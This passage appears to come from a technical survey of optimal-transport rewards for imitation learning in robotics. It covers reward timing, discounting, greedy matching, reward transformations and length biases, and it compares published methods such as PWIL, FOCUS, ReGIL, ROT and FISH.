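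The usual program calculates each step's transport reward from the coupling after the episode ends. The reward for step t therefore depends on the whole trajectory, including the states the agent reached after that step.

A program can instead give a running reward, computed during the episode from the states visited so far. Once given, the reward for a step never changes, but it cannot reflect what the agent does next.

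In the simplest scheme, the agent receives a reward of 0 at every step except the last, when it receives minus the transport cost of the whole trajectory.

Without discounting, per-step transport rewards computed after the episode give the same return as a single reward at its end, since both add up to minus the transport cost. Rewards computed during the episode usually add up to a different total, which depends on the rule used to compute them.

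### What discounting does

Discounting multiplies a reward given at the final step T by γ^(T−1). If every episode has the same length, this factor is the same for every trajectory, so discounting doesn't change their ranking. But the factor can be tiny. In a 125-step episode, it is 0.29 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.000002 at γ = 0.9. The differences in reward between trajectories shrink by the same factor, so errors in the critic's estimates can easily hide them.

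With per-step or running rewards, discounting weights each step differently, which can change how agents rank. Suppose that in a 100-step episode, one agent's only error adds 0.01 to the transport cost at the first step, and another agent's only error adds 0.02 at the last. At γ = 0.99, the late error counts for only 0.0074, so the agent with the larger error gets the higher return. Robot tasks often succeed or fail in the last few steps, where discounting reduces the penalty for mistakes the most. A perfect copy gets a reward of 0 at every step if the coupling is exact, so these reversals matter only when the agent can't copy the expert exactly.

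Discounting also makes the return depend on which optimal plan the solver picks. In the running example, where the expert visits 0, 1 and 2, an agent that stays at 1 has an undiscounted return of −2/3 under every optimal plan. At γ = 0.9, its return is −0.57 if the plan puts the whole cost on the last two steps and −0.63 if it puts the whole cost on the first two.

A designer can make the transport cost and the discount consistent. Zhu and colleagues define a policy's discounted occupancy, which weights the states it visits by powers of γ and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the coupling uses such weights for both trajectories instead of the equal shares 1/T and 1/T', and the program divides the cost of row t by γ^(t−1), the discounted return is exactly minus the new transport cost.

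These weights make the cost slightly sensitive to order. At γ = 0.9, the reversed walk 2, 1, 0 has 0.37 of its mass at position 2, where the expert has 0.30. Its transport cost with squared distance is therefore 0.14 instead of 0. At γ = 0.99, the cost is 0.013.

### A later action can change an earlier reward

Most reinforcement learning algorithms credit an action only with the rewards that come after it. This is normally safe, because an action can't change rewards already earned. But with per-step transport rewards, an action can change the rewards for earlier steps, because the coupling depends on the whole trajectory.

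A constructed example shows how this can mislead the learner. The expert visits states 0 and 10, and the agent is at 1 and can go to either 0 or 9. Each state has half of the mass, and the ground cost is absolute distance.

If the agent goes to 0, the optimal plan matches that visit with the expert's 0 and the agent's earlier visit to 1 with the expert's 10. The visit to 0 earns 0 and the visit to 1 earns −4.5, for a total of −4.5. If the agent goes to 9, the plan matches 1 with 0 and 9 with 10. Each visit then earns −0.5, for a total of −1.

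Going to 9 is much better overall, but a learner that counts only later rewards compares a reward of 0 for going to 0 with −0.5 for going to 9, and goes to 0. The loss of 4.5 is stored at the wrong step, so the learner attributes it to whichever action brought the agent to 1. It may then learn to avoid 1, even though the agent could have done well from there.

This example assumes that an action earns the reward of the state it leads to. Some programs instead give an action the reward of the state where the agent took it, and then the −4.5 does penalize going to 0. The problem returns if the agent visits another state before choosing. Suppose the expert also visits 100, and the agent visits 1, then 100, then either 0 or 9. Ending at 0 gives rewards of −3, 0 and 0, while ending at 9 gives −1/3, 0 and −1/3. Under either convention, the −3 belongs to a step before the choice.

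Fu and colleagues call such rewards non-stationary because the same step can receive different rewards in different episodes, and they warn that this could make critic training less stable. *FOCUS* also notes that later actions can affect earlier rewards, so its critic is only a surrogate, not an exact estimate of future reward. Neither paper measures how often this leads an agent to a worse trajectory.

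*FOCUS* reduces the problem by differentiating through the Sinkhorn iterations, so each policy update accounts for how a later action changes earlier rewards in the same 32-step window. Although the critic is inexact, including it in the *FOCUS* ablations raised the average return on all four tasks with a cosine ground cost and on three of the four with a squared-difference cost.

A learner could also credit each action with the return of the whole episode, including rewards received before the action. In the example, going to 0 would then score −4.5 and going to 9 would score −1. This adds noise, because most of the reward an agent receives before an action usually has nothing to do with that action.

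The problem persists when learning from stored data. Luo and colleagues label finished trajectories, so the rewards stay fixed during training. But an offline learner may combine the start of one trajectory with the end of another, and the rewards on each part come from a coupling computed for the whole of its original trajectory.

### Greedy matching

Dadashi and colleagues designed Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning to give rewards during the episode. They argue that waiting for the optimal coupling is a problem for agents that learn as they act and for long tasks.

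At the start of an episode, each expert state has room for 1/T' of the mass. When the agent reaches a new state, the program has 1/T to place. It puts as much as will fit on the nearest expert state with room left, then moves to the next nearest until it has placed the full 1/T. The reward for the step is a decreasing function of the sum of each distance times the mass placed there.

For example, if the agent has two states and the expert has four, each agent state is matched to two expert states. If both have the same number, each agent state is matched to the nearest remaining expert state, which is then removed from the list.

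By the end of the episode, the program has used up all of the agent's mass and filled every expert state. The greedy plan therefore satisfies both marginal constraints, so its cost can't be lower than the optimal plan's.

Greedy matching can give a higher total distance than the best matching, because it may pair an early agent state with an expert state that would be better matched to a later one. Suppose the expert visits 0 and 3, while the agent visits 2 and then 5. Greedy matching pairs 2 with 3, the nearer of the two, which leaves 5 to pair with 0. The total distance is 1 + 5 = 6. The best matching pairs 2 with 0 and 5 with 3, for a total of 2 + 2 = 4.

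The same mistake can change which move earns more reward. Suppose the agent at 2 can go on to 3 or turn back to 1.5. The best matchings give totals of 2 and 2.5, so going on is better. Greedy matching gives 4 and 2.5, because the visit to 2 has already used up the expert's 3. An agent that gets ahead of the demonstration can therefore earn more by turning back before it reaches the end.

If the ground cost is a true distance, these errors don't create new perfect scores, because the greedy cost is zero exactly when the optimal cost is zero. But the greedy reward ignores order, as the optimal plan does, so the reversed walk 2, 1, 0 still has a cost of 0.

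The reward for a state also depends on which expert states still have capacity. If an agent stays at 0 in the running example, the greedy costs of its three steps under squared distance are 0, 1/3 and 4/3, rising as the nearby expert states fill up. A critic that takes only the agent's current position as input can't distinguish these three visits, so it averages over them.

Dadashi and colleagues tested the greedy method on six simulated control tasks against DAC, an adversarial imitation method. They used 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations and, on all tasks but one, kept only one in every 20 transitions. The greedy method had the higher final return on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a similar return on Walker2d and a lower one on Reacher. DAC learned from fewer interactions on HalfCheetah, Ant and Reacher. On Humanoid, only 7 of 729 training runs in a search over DAC's settings reached an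 average return above 1,000, while the greedy method exceeded 7,000 with one demonstration.

They also computed the exact Wasserstein distance at the end of episodes and found that the greedy upper bound was close to it. This suggests that the greedy approximation had little error on the trajectories those agents produced, but it doesn't rule out large errors on other trajectories.

One ablation removed the column constraint by keeping filled expert states available, so that each could receive unlimited mass. This amounts to nearest-neighbour matching. Returns dropped significantly on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which is further evidence that the constraint helps.

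The greedy reward was only partly responsible for the method's success. Dadashi and colleagues also started training with a replay buffer full of expert transitions, each labelled with the maximum reward. Leaving these out reduced performance, significantly on Walker2d and Ant.

In a separate door-opening experiment, the program computed the reward from images alone, and the door moved between episodes. With an encoder trained on 25 human demonstrations, the agent learned to open the door consistently.

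More recent results are less favourable. *FOCUS* tested a version that matches pairs of consecutive states instead of states and actions, with eight demonstrations per task. It also tested OOPS, which computes a smoothed coupling over the whole finished episode. The table gives each method's return as a percentage of the expert's.

| Task | Greedy matching | OOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 78 | 93 |
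| Ant | 35 | 88 |
| Humanoid | 40 | 1 |
| Humanoid with 152 muscles | 9 | 0.2 |

The method that waited for the full episode did much better on Ant and much worse on Humanoid. The two methods also used different learners, network sizes and reward transformations, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from timing.

### A single final payment

A final payment avoids the problems of both rewritten rewards and greedy matching. Every action comes before the payment, so the learner credits each one with the cost of the whole trajectory. In the example where the agent at 1 chooses between 0 and 9, only the usual per-step rewards favour the wrong choice:

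| Payment scheme | Reward after going to 0 | Reward after going to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step, from the finished coupling | 0 | −0.5 |
| Greedy matching, minus the cost | −5 | −0.5 |
| Single final payment | −4.5 | −1 |
| Change in transport cost | +0.5 | +4 |

The last row is a running reward whose total equals minus the exact transport cost. After each step, the program computes the transport cost between the agent's states so far, weighted equally, and the whole demonstration. The first reward is minus this cost, and each later reward is the amount by which the cost has fallen since the previous step. The agent at 1 starts with a cost of 5. Moving to 0 would reduce it to 4.5, and moving to 9 would reduce it to 1.

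Later actions can't change the cost so far, so without discounting the learner ranks actions by the final transport cost. However, the program must solve a transport problem at every step. None of the imitation methods described so far uses this reward.

Giving the reward only at the end of an episode requires solving just one transport problem, but it provides little information for learning. A robot that makes 100 good moves and one bad one receives a single number that doesn't identify the bad move. The reward also depends on every state in the episode, while the critic's input is usually only the current state. When two episodes end in the same state, their rewards can be very different, and the critic cannot predict which reward each will receive.

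No experiment described here trains an agent on a single transport reward given at the end of the episode. The closest evidence is from an agent that Fu and colleagues trained on the sparse true task reward. On seven of nine tasks, it succeeded in 14% of test episodes or fewer. A final transport reward would also distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, so these results may overstate the difficulty of learning from one.

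Giving the reward at the end of the episode doesn't change any trajectory's transport cost. The reversed walk still scores the same as the expert's, differences that the encoder misses still don't lower the reward, and finishing early can still score worse than never finishing.

### When later rewards hinder early learning

Even fixed rewards can mislead a learner that hasn't mastered the later part of the task. In *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) observed this on Basketball, a Meta-world task in which a robot arm must pick up a ball and put it in a basket. The trained agent swept the ball out of the camera's view and then moved its empty gripper to the basket. When the demonstration ended with the grasp, the same method quickly learned to pick up the ball.

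The agent sometimes lifted the ball while exploring, but then dropped it or failed to carry it to the basket. These episodes earned more reward at first and much less later. The critic therefore learned that lifting the ball was worse than pushing it away.

A lower discount factor gives later losses less weight. Suppose lifting the ball earns 0.2 more per step for five steps, then 0.1 less per step for the next 50. At γ = 0.99, the discounted gain is 0.98 and the loss is 3.76, so the learner avoids lifting. At γ = 0.9, the gain is 0.82 and the loss is 0.59, so lifting is worthwhile.

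The learner was observed sweeping the ball away, but this is probably not a degenerate policy. Liu and colleagues write that it maximises the total reward, although they also call such solutions locally optimal. A perfect copy of the demonstration would earn more as long as the encoder can detect the ball, so the learner seems to have stopped at a policy that small changes could not improve.

But a low discount factor gives the agent little reason to learn the end of the task. Automatic discount scheduling starts with a low γ and raises it as the agent makes progress. To measure progress, it finds the nearest demonstration frame to each of the agent's frames, then finds the longest increasing subsequence of these frame numbers. For 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, one such subsequence is 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, with a length of five.

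The program keeps a number k, the number of steps that it judges the agent to have mastered. It raises k by one if the agent's first k + 1 frames follow some demonstration at least 90% as well as the worst-matched pair of demonstrations follow each other. The discount factor is then

γ = 0.2^(1/k)

so the weight of every reward after step k is at most 0.2. This gives a γ of about 0.90 when k is 15, and 0.97 when k is 50.

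This test of progress uses the same ground cost as the reward. If the encoder can't detect the ball, an empty gripper that follows the right path counts as progress, and γ rises before the agent learns to grasp. The rule for k also needs at least two demonstrations because it compares them with each other.

Liu and colleagues tested the schedule on nine Meta-world tasks, with ten demonstration videos per task and eight training runs. They claim in the abstract that it significantly outperformed earlier methods on all nine tasks, but in the results section they report the highest final success rate on only seven. The schedule did better than fixed discount factors of 0.9, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99, and generally better than schedules that raised γ at a preset pace.

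They also tried showing the agent only the start of the demonstration and lengthening it during training. This did better than ordinary transport, which supports their explanation that later rewards hinder learning, but worse than discount scheduling. They suggest that if the program underestimates progress, a shortened demonstration gives the agent no feedback on what comes next, while a low discount factor still gives it some.

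Fu and colleagues compared the schedule with two fixed discount factors in a harder setting, with two demonstrations per task and a goal that moved between episodes. All three agents used ordinary transport rewards. The table gives their average success rates in percent over five training runs.

| Task | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 | Automatic schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.0 | 76.6 | 42.2 |
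| Button-press | 88.8 | 85.2 | 89.0 |
| Door-lock | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Door-open | 46.2 | 30.2 | 52.0 |
| Hand-insert | 29.0 | 11.2 | 35.0 |
| Lever-pull | 15.4 | 35.6 | 21.2 |
| Push | 14.2 | 7.0 | 17.2 |
| Stick-push | 0.0 | 48.8 | 20.0 |
| Window-open | 54.0 | 22.4 | 43.6 |

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 turned complete failure into frequent success on Basketball and Stick-push, with the coupling and ground cost unchanged. So, at least on those two tasks, the failures at 0.99 don't prove that the transport cost ranks trajectories wrongly. But the lower γ did worse on six of the nine tasks. The difference on Door-open is unreliable because the results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 34 points.

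The need to learn early steps first does not fully explain the pattern. Hand-insert also requires the arm to grasp a block before moving it, yet the lower discount reduced success there. Fu and colleagues report that agents on this task often copied the arm's movement without the block. They attribute this to the encoder, because the block is close in colour to the table. If they are right, changing the discount can't fix this failure.

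The automatic schedule averaged 35.9%, almost the same as the 35.5% for a fixed γ of 0.9. It was also inconsistent, with a standard deviation of 40 points on Stick-push, which is what one run with 100% success and four with none would give. The inconsistency may be partly because, with only two demonstrations, the test of progress depends on a single comparison between them.

### A reward based on recent observations

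*ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) computes rewards from only the agent's past and current observations, so it doesn't have to rewrite earlier rewards. It learns from one demonstration. At each step, it finds the demonstration frames that look most like the current image and selects the latest of them. It then uses a form of dynamic time warping to align the agent's last H + 1 images with the demonstration up to that frame. The alignment can start and end anywhere in this part of the demonstration. The reward is minus the total alignment cost, divided by H + 1.

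Unlike greedy matching, this rule doesn't use up expert states, so the agent can park at one demonstration frame. All of its recent images can then align with that frame at zero alignment cost, earning the agent 0 at every step, the same as a perfect copy. Choosing the latest of the similar frames is meant to favour progress, but the alignment may end at an earlier frame, so the agent can still park without penalty. This follows from the formula, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that trained agents parked.

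Other parts of the method discourage parking without changing its score. Early in training, the agent replays the expert's actions from the matching part of the demonstration. The program stores successful episodes, and a cloning loss whose weight falls over time keeps the policy close to them.

To test the reward separately, Zhang and colleagues kept this exploration method and replaced the reward with either TemporalOT's masked transport or the cosine similarity to a single retrieved frame. Masked transport and ReGIL's reward both did much better than the single-frame reward. ReGIL's reward had a clearer advantage over masked transport on Meta-world than on LIBERO, a set of longer manipulation tasks, where the two were comparable. The two rewards differ in how they match frames and in when they become available, so the gain on Meta-world isn't necessarily due to timing. The LIBERO results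 do show that a reward computed without later frames can work about as well as masked transport.

The method also worked on a real robot arm, which learned three tasks with less than an hour of online training each. When the target's position varied, ReGIL succeeded in 80.0% of trials, compared with 68.3% for a version that explored the same way but only cloned the successful episodes. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.144), and with the target in its original place both versions succeeded in 96.7% of trials. Reinforcement learning without guided exploration succeeded in only 45.0% of trials with varying targets, so the exploration seems to have contributed more than the reward.

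## Turning cost into reward: sign, scale and episode length

The per-step transport reward is the negative of each state's share of the transport cost. Few published methods give it to the learner unchanged. Most multiply it by the episode length and pass the result through an exponential, and some then shift it by a constant. These changes can alter which trajectory earns the most reward, even when the coupling and the ground cost stay the same.

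### Dividing by the episode length

Each of the T agent states in an episode carries 1/T of the mass, so the undiscounted sum of rewards is the negative of the average ground cost. If every state has the same ground cost c to the expert states it matches, the reward is −c/T at each step and the sum is −c for any episode length.

Because of this, an agent gains nothing just by stopping early. In the running example, the expert visits 0, 1 and 2, and the ground cost is squared distance. An episode that ends at the agent's first state, 0, has a transport cost of 5/3, the same as one that stays at 0 for three steps or for 300.

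The protection holds exactly only without discounting. At γ = 0.99, an agent with a constant ground cost c has a return of −0.96c over 10 steps, −0.63c over 100 and −0.10c over 1,000, so longer episodes are penalized less for the same average mismatch.

Computing rewards during the episode raises a further problem, because the episode's final length is not yet known. The greedy matching of Dadashi and colleagues gives each agent state 1/T of the mass, where T is the planned length. If the episode ends after a tenth of the planned steps, the agent has placed only a tenth of its mass, and the unfilled expert states add nothing to the cost. If the reward were minus this cost, ending the episode early would increase the agent's return.

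### Survival and termination bias

In a 1,000-step episode, raw rewards are about a thousandth the size of the ground costs. Multiplying by the episode length T restores their size, but the total penalty then grows with the number of steps. An agent whose episode ends after one step at a cost of 0.5 earns −0.5, while an agent that follows the expert for ten steps at a cost of 0.1 each earns −1. The agent that stopped early therefore scores higher, and this preference for ending the episode is called termination bias. Averaging over the episode gives costs of 0.5 and 0.1, which ranks the two agents correctly.

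Positive rewards have the opposite effect, called survival bias. If the reward for each step is exp(−cost), fifty steps with a per-step cost of 1 earn a total of about 18.4, while ten perfect steps, with zero cost, earn 10. In general, m steps at cost c earn more in total than n perfect steps whenever c is below log(m/n). An episode five times as long as a perfect one therefore earns more if its cost per step is below about 1.6.

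The same problem had already come up in adversarial imitation, where the reward comes from the output of a network trained to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) identified an implicit bias in these rewards that works well in some environments and leads to sub-optimal behaviour in others. They designed the reward in their method, DAC, to be unbiased so that it would not need adjusting for each task.

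Whether a bias toward longer or shorter episodes does harm depends on what ends an episode. Positive rewards suit tasks that end in failure, such as walking until the robot falls, and negative rewards suit tasks that end in success. A walking robot given negative rewards may fall over to stop losing reward, and a robot given positive rewards for reaching a goal may hover beside it to keep collecting them.

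If every episode has the same length, neither bias arises, because adding a constant to each step's reward adds the same amount to every trajectory's total. The simulated control tasks HalfCheetah and Reacher run for a fixed number of steps, as do the Meta-world tasks in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid normally end early if the robot falls, so an agent given positive rewards learns to stay upright whether or not it imitates the expert.

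Dadashi and colleagues note that a score of 5,000 on Humanoid, which other work treats as solving the task, corresponds to standing. That score therefore indicates how much survival alone is worth. Their own agent scored well above 5,000, so survival bias cannot explain the whole result.

Their door-opening task combines positive rewards with an episode that ends on success. They added this ending themselves and say it suppresses the incentive to survive. But on its own, it gives the agent a reason to leave the door shut, since opening the door forfeits all later rewards. The trained agent still opened the door consistently. Greedy matching may have helped, because an agent that waits uses up the nearby expert states and earns less at each step, but the experiment did not test this.

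A designer can also remove the bias by extending every episode to a fixed length. If an episode ends early, the agent stays in an artificial final state, where each remaining step has a cost D that the designer chooses. In the ten-step example, quitting then has a total cost of 0.5 + 9D, so following the expert scores higher if D is above 0.056. This works only if D is high enough to allow for the errors a learner will make.

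### Copying some states and abandoning the rest

Even when all episodes have the same length, applying a decreasing function to each step's cost can reverse the ranking of trajectories. Suppose one agent in the running example visits 0, 1 and 4, and another visits 1, 2 and 3. Before dividing by T, their matching costs are (0, 0, 4) and (1, 1, 1), which sum to 4 and 3. The second agent has the lower transport cost, but the first has the higher total exponential reward, 2.02 compared with 1.10.

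The reversal happens because the exponential flattens as the cost rises. A perfect match earns 1, so a step can lose at most 1, however far the agent strays. If the first agent went to 400 instead of 4, it would still earn 2. The reward therefore favours an agent that matches some expert states exactly and abandons the others over one that follows the whole demonstration with small errors.

If a 100-step demonstration inserts a peg during its last ten steps, an agent that copies the first 90 steps perfectly and then wanders off earns a total reward of at least 90. An agent that completes the insertion with a cost of 0.15 at every step earns 86. These examples are constructed but require no unusual geometry, and the skipped part could be any short stage on which success depends.

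The strength of the effect depends on scale. If the reward is exp(−β × cost), a small β makes it nearly linear over the costs that occur, which preserves the ranking of episodes of equal length. For the costs (0, 0, 4) and (1, 1, 1), the reversal disappears when β is below about 0.21. But a small β also brings every reward close to the maximum, so when episode lengths vary, the agent gains much more from surviving than from imitating well.

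### Why methods squash the cost anyway

Squashing keeps the critic's targets within bounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 5 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 500. Without squashing, an untrained agent can be so far from the demonstration that raw costs produce large targets and make learning unstable. Luo and colleagues squash their rewards because many offline algorithms are sensitive to reward scale. Yang and colleagues pass their critic's output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, to stabilise learning. Their rewards are also always positive, so the sign problem remains in methods from 2026.

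Squashing also reserves most of the reward's range for agents already close to the expert. With raw rewards, the difference between a good match and an excellent one is tiny compared with the range the critic has to cover. But squashing gives the learner less guidance far from the expert. Reducing a step's cost from 10 to 9 raises the raw reward by 1 but raises the exponential reward only from 0.00005 to 0.00012. A steep exponential therefore loses some of transport's advantage over measures that depend only on overlap.

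The table lists the functions that published methods use. The variable c is a step's average ground cost to the expert states it matches, which equals T times the step's share of the transport cost. n_S and n_A are the numbers of coordinates in a state and in an action.

| Method | Reward at each step | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dadashi and colleagues, control tasks | 5 exp(−5c / √(n_S + n_A)) | Positive |
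| Dadashi and colleagues, door opening | 5 exp(−c) | Positive |
| Luo and colleagues, locomotion | 5 exp(−5c / n_A) | Positive |
| Luo and colleagues, Antmaze | 5 exp(−c) − 2 | Either |
| AILOT | α exp(−κc), with positive constants α and κ | Positive |

The square root in the control-task formula compensates for the number of coordinates. Dadashi and colleagues divide each coordinate's error by that coordinate's standard deviation in the demonstrations. If every coordinate is off by one standard deviation, the distance is √(n_S + n_A) and the reward is 5e⁻⁵, or 0.03. If every error is a tenth as large, the reward is 3.03. The function is therefore steep enough for rankings to reverse at ordinary errors.

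The locomotion formula of Luo and colleagues is much flatter. Hopper's actions have three coordinates and a cosine cost cannot exceed 2, so the reward in a full-length episode never falls below 0.18. A state at right angles to every state in the demonstration has a cost of 1 and receives a reward of 0.94, so a thousand such steps give the same total reward as 189 perfect ones.

They list T as 1,000, the maximum episode length, and pad shorter episodes with zero-weight states. If T stays at 1,000 for a 100-step episode while each real state has a weight of 1/100, the exponent becomes ten times too large. A cosine cost of 0.3 on Hopper would then earn 0.03 per step instead of 3.03, further penalizing early falls.

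In Antmaze, a set of maze-navigation tasks for a four-legged robot, subtracting 2 makes the reward negative when c is above 0.92 and positive when it is below. Ending the episode therefore benefits an agent far from the demonstration and penalizes one close to it. On the locomotion tasks, Luo and colleagues multiply the rewards by a positive constant, which changes neither their sign nor the ranking.

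AILOT does not count matches to the part of the demonstration it skips, so a step matched entirely to that part receives the maximum reward, α.

Zhu and colleagues write that multiplying by T before squashing makes rewards independent of the horizon. That is true of a single step's reward, but the total over an episode still depends on the number of steps.

### FOCUS and its three transformations

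*FOCUS* compares short windows of behaviour instead of whole episodes. At each update, the agent acts for 32 steps, and the program draws eight 32-step segments at random from the demonstrations. It computes a smoothed coupling between the agent's window and each segment, which gives eight transport costs ℓ_1, …, ℓ_8. Segment k receives a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ_k/0.5), and each agent step's cost is the weighted average of its costs under the eight couplings.

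The weighting lets the agent learn from the segments closest to what it is already doing, even if it is at a different point in the demonstration. With two segments costing 0.2 and 1.2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the weighted cost is 0.32. If the agent moves further from the second segment, raising that segment's cost to 2.2, its weight drops to 0.02 and the weighted cost falls to 0.24. The agent can thus improve its score by getting worse at a segment it already matches badly. The paper derives this effect in general form and notes that a high-cost segment can push the policy in the opposite direction.

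The program then turns each step's cost L into a reward with one of three functions:

| Step cost L | −L | exp(−L) | −log(1 − exp(−L) + 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 16.12 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.90 | 2.35 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

All three decrease as L rises, so they rank individual steps identically. The paper warns that they do not in general preserve the ranking of policies once rewards are summed over time. The logarithmic reward is the most extreme, totaling 32.3 for step costs of (0, 0, 4) and 1.4 for (1, 1, 1).

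An ablation compared the functions on four simulated robots, with six training runs per setting. The table shows the results for a squared-difference ground cost, as a percentage of the expert's return.

| Reward | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid | Humanoid with 152 muscles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−L) | 98.8 | 81.8 | 81.6 | 91.2 |
| Logarithmic | 99.3 | 66.2 | 43.2 | 45.8 |
| −L | 81.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
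| −L, without a critic | 87.0 | 60.2 | 1.2 | 15.5 |

The paper argues that the raw reward gives the critic large targets early in training, when costs are large, and varies too little near the expert. Termination bias could also explain the failures. Dividing by the window length normalises the cost of each window, but the costs of successive windows still add up. Suppose an untrained agent has an average ground cost of 2 and the window is 32 steps long, so each step earns −2/32. If a fall ends the episode, then at γ = 0.99 falling after 32 steps gives a return of −1.7, while staying up indefinitely gives −6.25, so the agent does better to fall.

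Removing the critic, which estimates the rewards beyond the current window, raised the average return on all four robots. We would expect this under either explanation, and the paper does not report whether the failed agents fell.

The costs are small enough to suggest that the reward's sign matters more than the shape of the function. An average ground cost of 2 is typical for two randomly chosen expert transitions and gives L = 0.0625. For costs this small, exp(−L) is almost exactly 1 − L, which is the raw reward plus a bonus of 1 per step. The two functions differ in shape only when the agent is much further from the expert. The ablation did not include an agent trained on 1 − L, which would show whether the bonus or the bound on large costs makes the difference.

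With a cosine ground cost, the logarithmic reward did better than the exponential on every robot, reaching 93.4% against 36.3% on Humanoid and 89.4% against 27.3% on the muscle-driven version. This is probably because the exponential reward barely varies at this scale. A cosine cost cannot exceed 2, so L never exceeds 0.0625 and the exponential reward stays between 0.94 and 1 whatever the agent does. The logarithmic reward ranges from 2.8 to 16.1 over the same costs. The paper concludes that designers should choose the transformation and the ground cost together.

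### Can an agent repeat one easy segment?

The program draws new segments for each window, so successive windows need not match successive parts of the demonstration. The column constraint applies within each segment, so an agent cannot earn a perfect score by copying only half of a segment, but it can match the same segment in every window.

Suppose a demonstration has ten equally long and equally different stages, and segments start only at the beginning of a stage. The eight draws include any given stage 57% of the time, so an agent's current stage is among the candidates in 57% of windows whether the agent copies the whole demonstration faithfully or repeats the first stage over and over. Both agents earn the same reward on average, but if the first stage is easier to copy accurately, the repeating agent earns more.

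Stages that take up more of the demonstration have a further advantage. If the expert stands still for three of the ten stages, the draws include at least one motionless segment 94% of the time. A degenerate policy that holds the same pose throughout therefore finds a close match that often, and scores higher than a faithful copy, which finds one in about 68% of windows averaged over the whole demonstration.

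The experiments in *FOCUS* do not test for this. All four tasks involve periodic walking, running or hopping, with an estimated gait cycle of 20 to 37 steps. A 32-step window covers most or all of a cycle, so repeating one segment is the correct behaviour. The high returns show that the agents repeated a useful part of the demonstration, which leaves open whether they would work through a demonstration whose stages differ.

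One diagnostic tests how well the method selects segments, but its query windows come from held-out expert trajectories rather than trained agents. The researchers paired each window with a segment about half a gait cycle out of phase and seven random alternatives. The segment with the lowest transport cost was close to the correct phase in 46% to 72% of cases, depending on the robot. With fifteen alternatives, more than 95% of the pools contained a suitable segment, but the segment with the lowest transport cost was suitable in only 57% to 87% of cases.

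The paper acknowledges that its local matching can underrepresent rare phases and favour fragmentary matches, and doesn't ensure a policy reaches every subgoal in order. It leaves manipulation and other non-periodic tasks to future work. In those tasks, an agent could gain by repeating an easy stage.

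## Limiting where the agent can search

An exploitable reward does harm only if the learner finds a policy that exploits it. The reversed walk 2, 1, 0 earns as much transport reward as the expert's 0, 1, 2, but this matters only if the agent tries it. A designer can therefore get good behaviour from a flawed reward by making degenerate policies hard to reach. They can penalise departures from the expert's actions, allow only corrections to an existing policy, or train the agent on a fixed set of recordings. These restrictions don't change the transport reward of any trajectory, so they prevent exploitation only while they remain in force.

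### Adding a cloning loss

Regularized Optimal Transport trains the agent in two phases. In the first, Haldar and colleagues train an encoder and a policy by behaviour cloning, and store a frozen copy of the result. In the second, the agent starts from the cloned policy and acts in the environment. The program labels each finished episode with transport rewards, a critic learns from them, and the policy maximises

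(1 − λ) × average of Q(s, π(s)) − αλ × average of ‖a_e − π(s_e)‖²

Here Q is the critic's estimate of the return, π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and a_e is the expert's action in the demonstrated state s_e. The first average covers states from the agent's own experience, and the second covers the demonstrations. The constant α is 0.03.

The weight λ changes during training and equals the share of sampled states in which the critic assigns a higher value to the frozen policy's action than to the current policy's. At λ = 0.9, a squared action error of 1 cancels a gain of 0.27 in estimated return. At λ = 0.5 it cancels only 0.03, and at λ = 0 the cloning loss has no effect. This is meant to keep the agent close to the cloned policy early in training, then let it move away once it does better.

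However, the critic that sets λ is trained on the transport reward. If a degenerate policy earns more of that reward than the cloned one, an accurate critic will assign its actions higher values, and λ will fall towards 0. The cloning loss then fades just as the agent starts to exploit the reward. The loss protects the agent from an untrained critic, but may not protect it from a well-trained critic with a flawed reward. ReGIL's cloning loss also fades, though on a schedule.

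The loss also applies only to demonstrated states. It penalises an agent that stays at the expert's starting position, because the expert moved from there. But heavy smoothing favours hovering near the expert's average state, which the expert may never have visited. If so, the loss restrains the agent only to the extent that the network outputs similar actions for similar states.

Haldar and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated tasks, using camera images. It reached 90% of the expert's performance 7.8 times faster on average than the strongest earlier methods. It was slower on one task, Fetch Push, where it needed 1.1 million steps and the adversarial method DAC needed 600,000. On two Meta-world tasks, neither it nor its strongest competitor reached 90% within the million steps allowed.

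The real-robot experiments show that a cloning loss does not guarantee improvement over cloning alone. When Haldar and colleagues combined the same pretraining and cloning loss with DAC's adversarial reward, the agent succeeded in 14.6% of trials, compared with 36.1% for cloning alone and 90.1% with transport rewards. They attribute the poor result to slow learning early in training.

In an ablation on simulated tasks, starting from the cloned policy made little difference without the cloning loss. The loss helped even with a randomly initialized policy, but efficient learning required both. The researchers attribute this to the untrained critic, as they did in the navigation task.

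These results don't show that the loss kept agents away from degenerate policies, because the loss can also help when the reward is sound. When Haldar and colleagues added the pretraining and the loss to an agent trained on the true task reward, that agent learned faster too.

### Correcting a base policy

In FISH, Haldar and colleagues leave the starting policy unchanged and train a second policy, called the residual policy, to correct it. At each step the robot executes

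a = a_b + a_r

where a_b is the base policy's action and a_r is the correction. The residual policy receives the encoded camera image and a_b, and it alone learns from the transport rewards. The base policy either replays the expert's actions in order or looks up the most similar demonstration images and combines the actions taken there.

The tests of FISH covered nine tasks across a robot arm, a four-fingered hand and a mobile robot. Each task had at most one minute of demonstrations and 20 minutes of practice, and the position of the object or robot varied. FISH succeeded in 93% of trials on average, compared with 20% for the base policies it started from. The rates for individual tasks are rough because each task had only five or ten trials.

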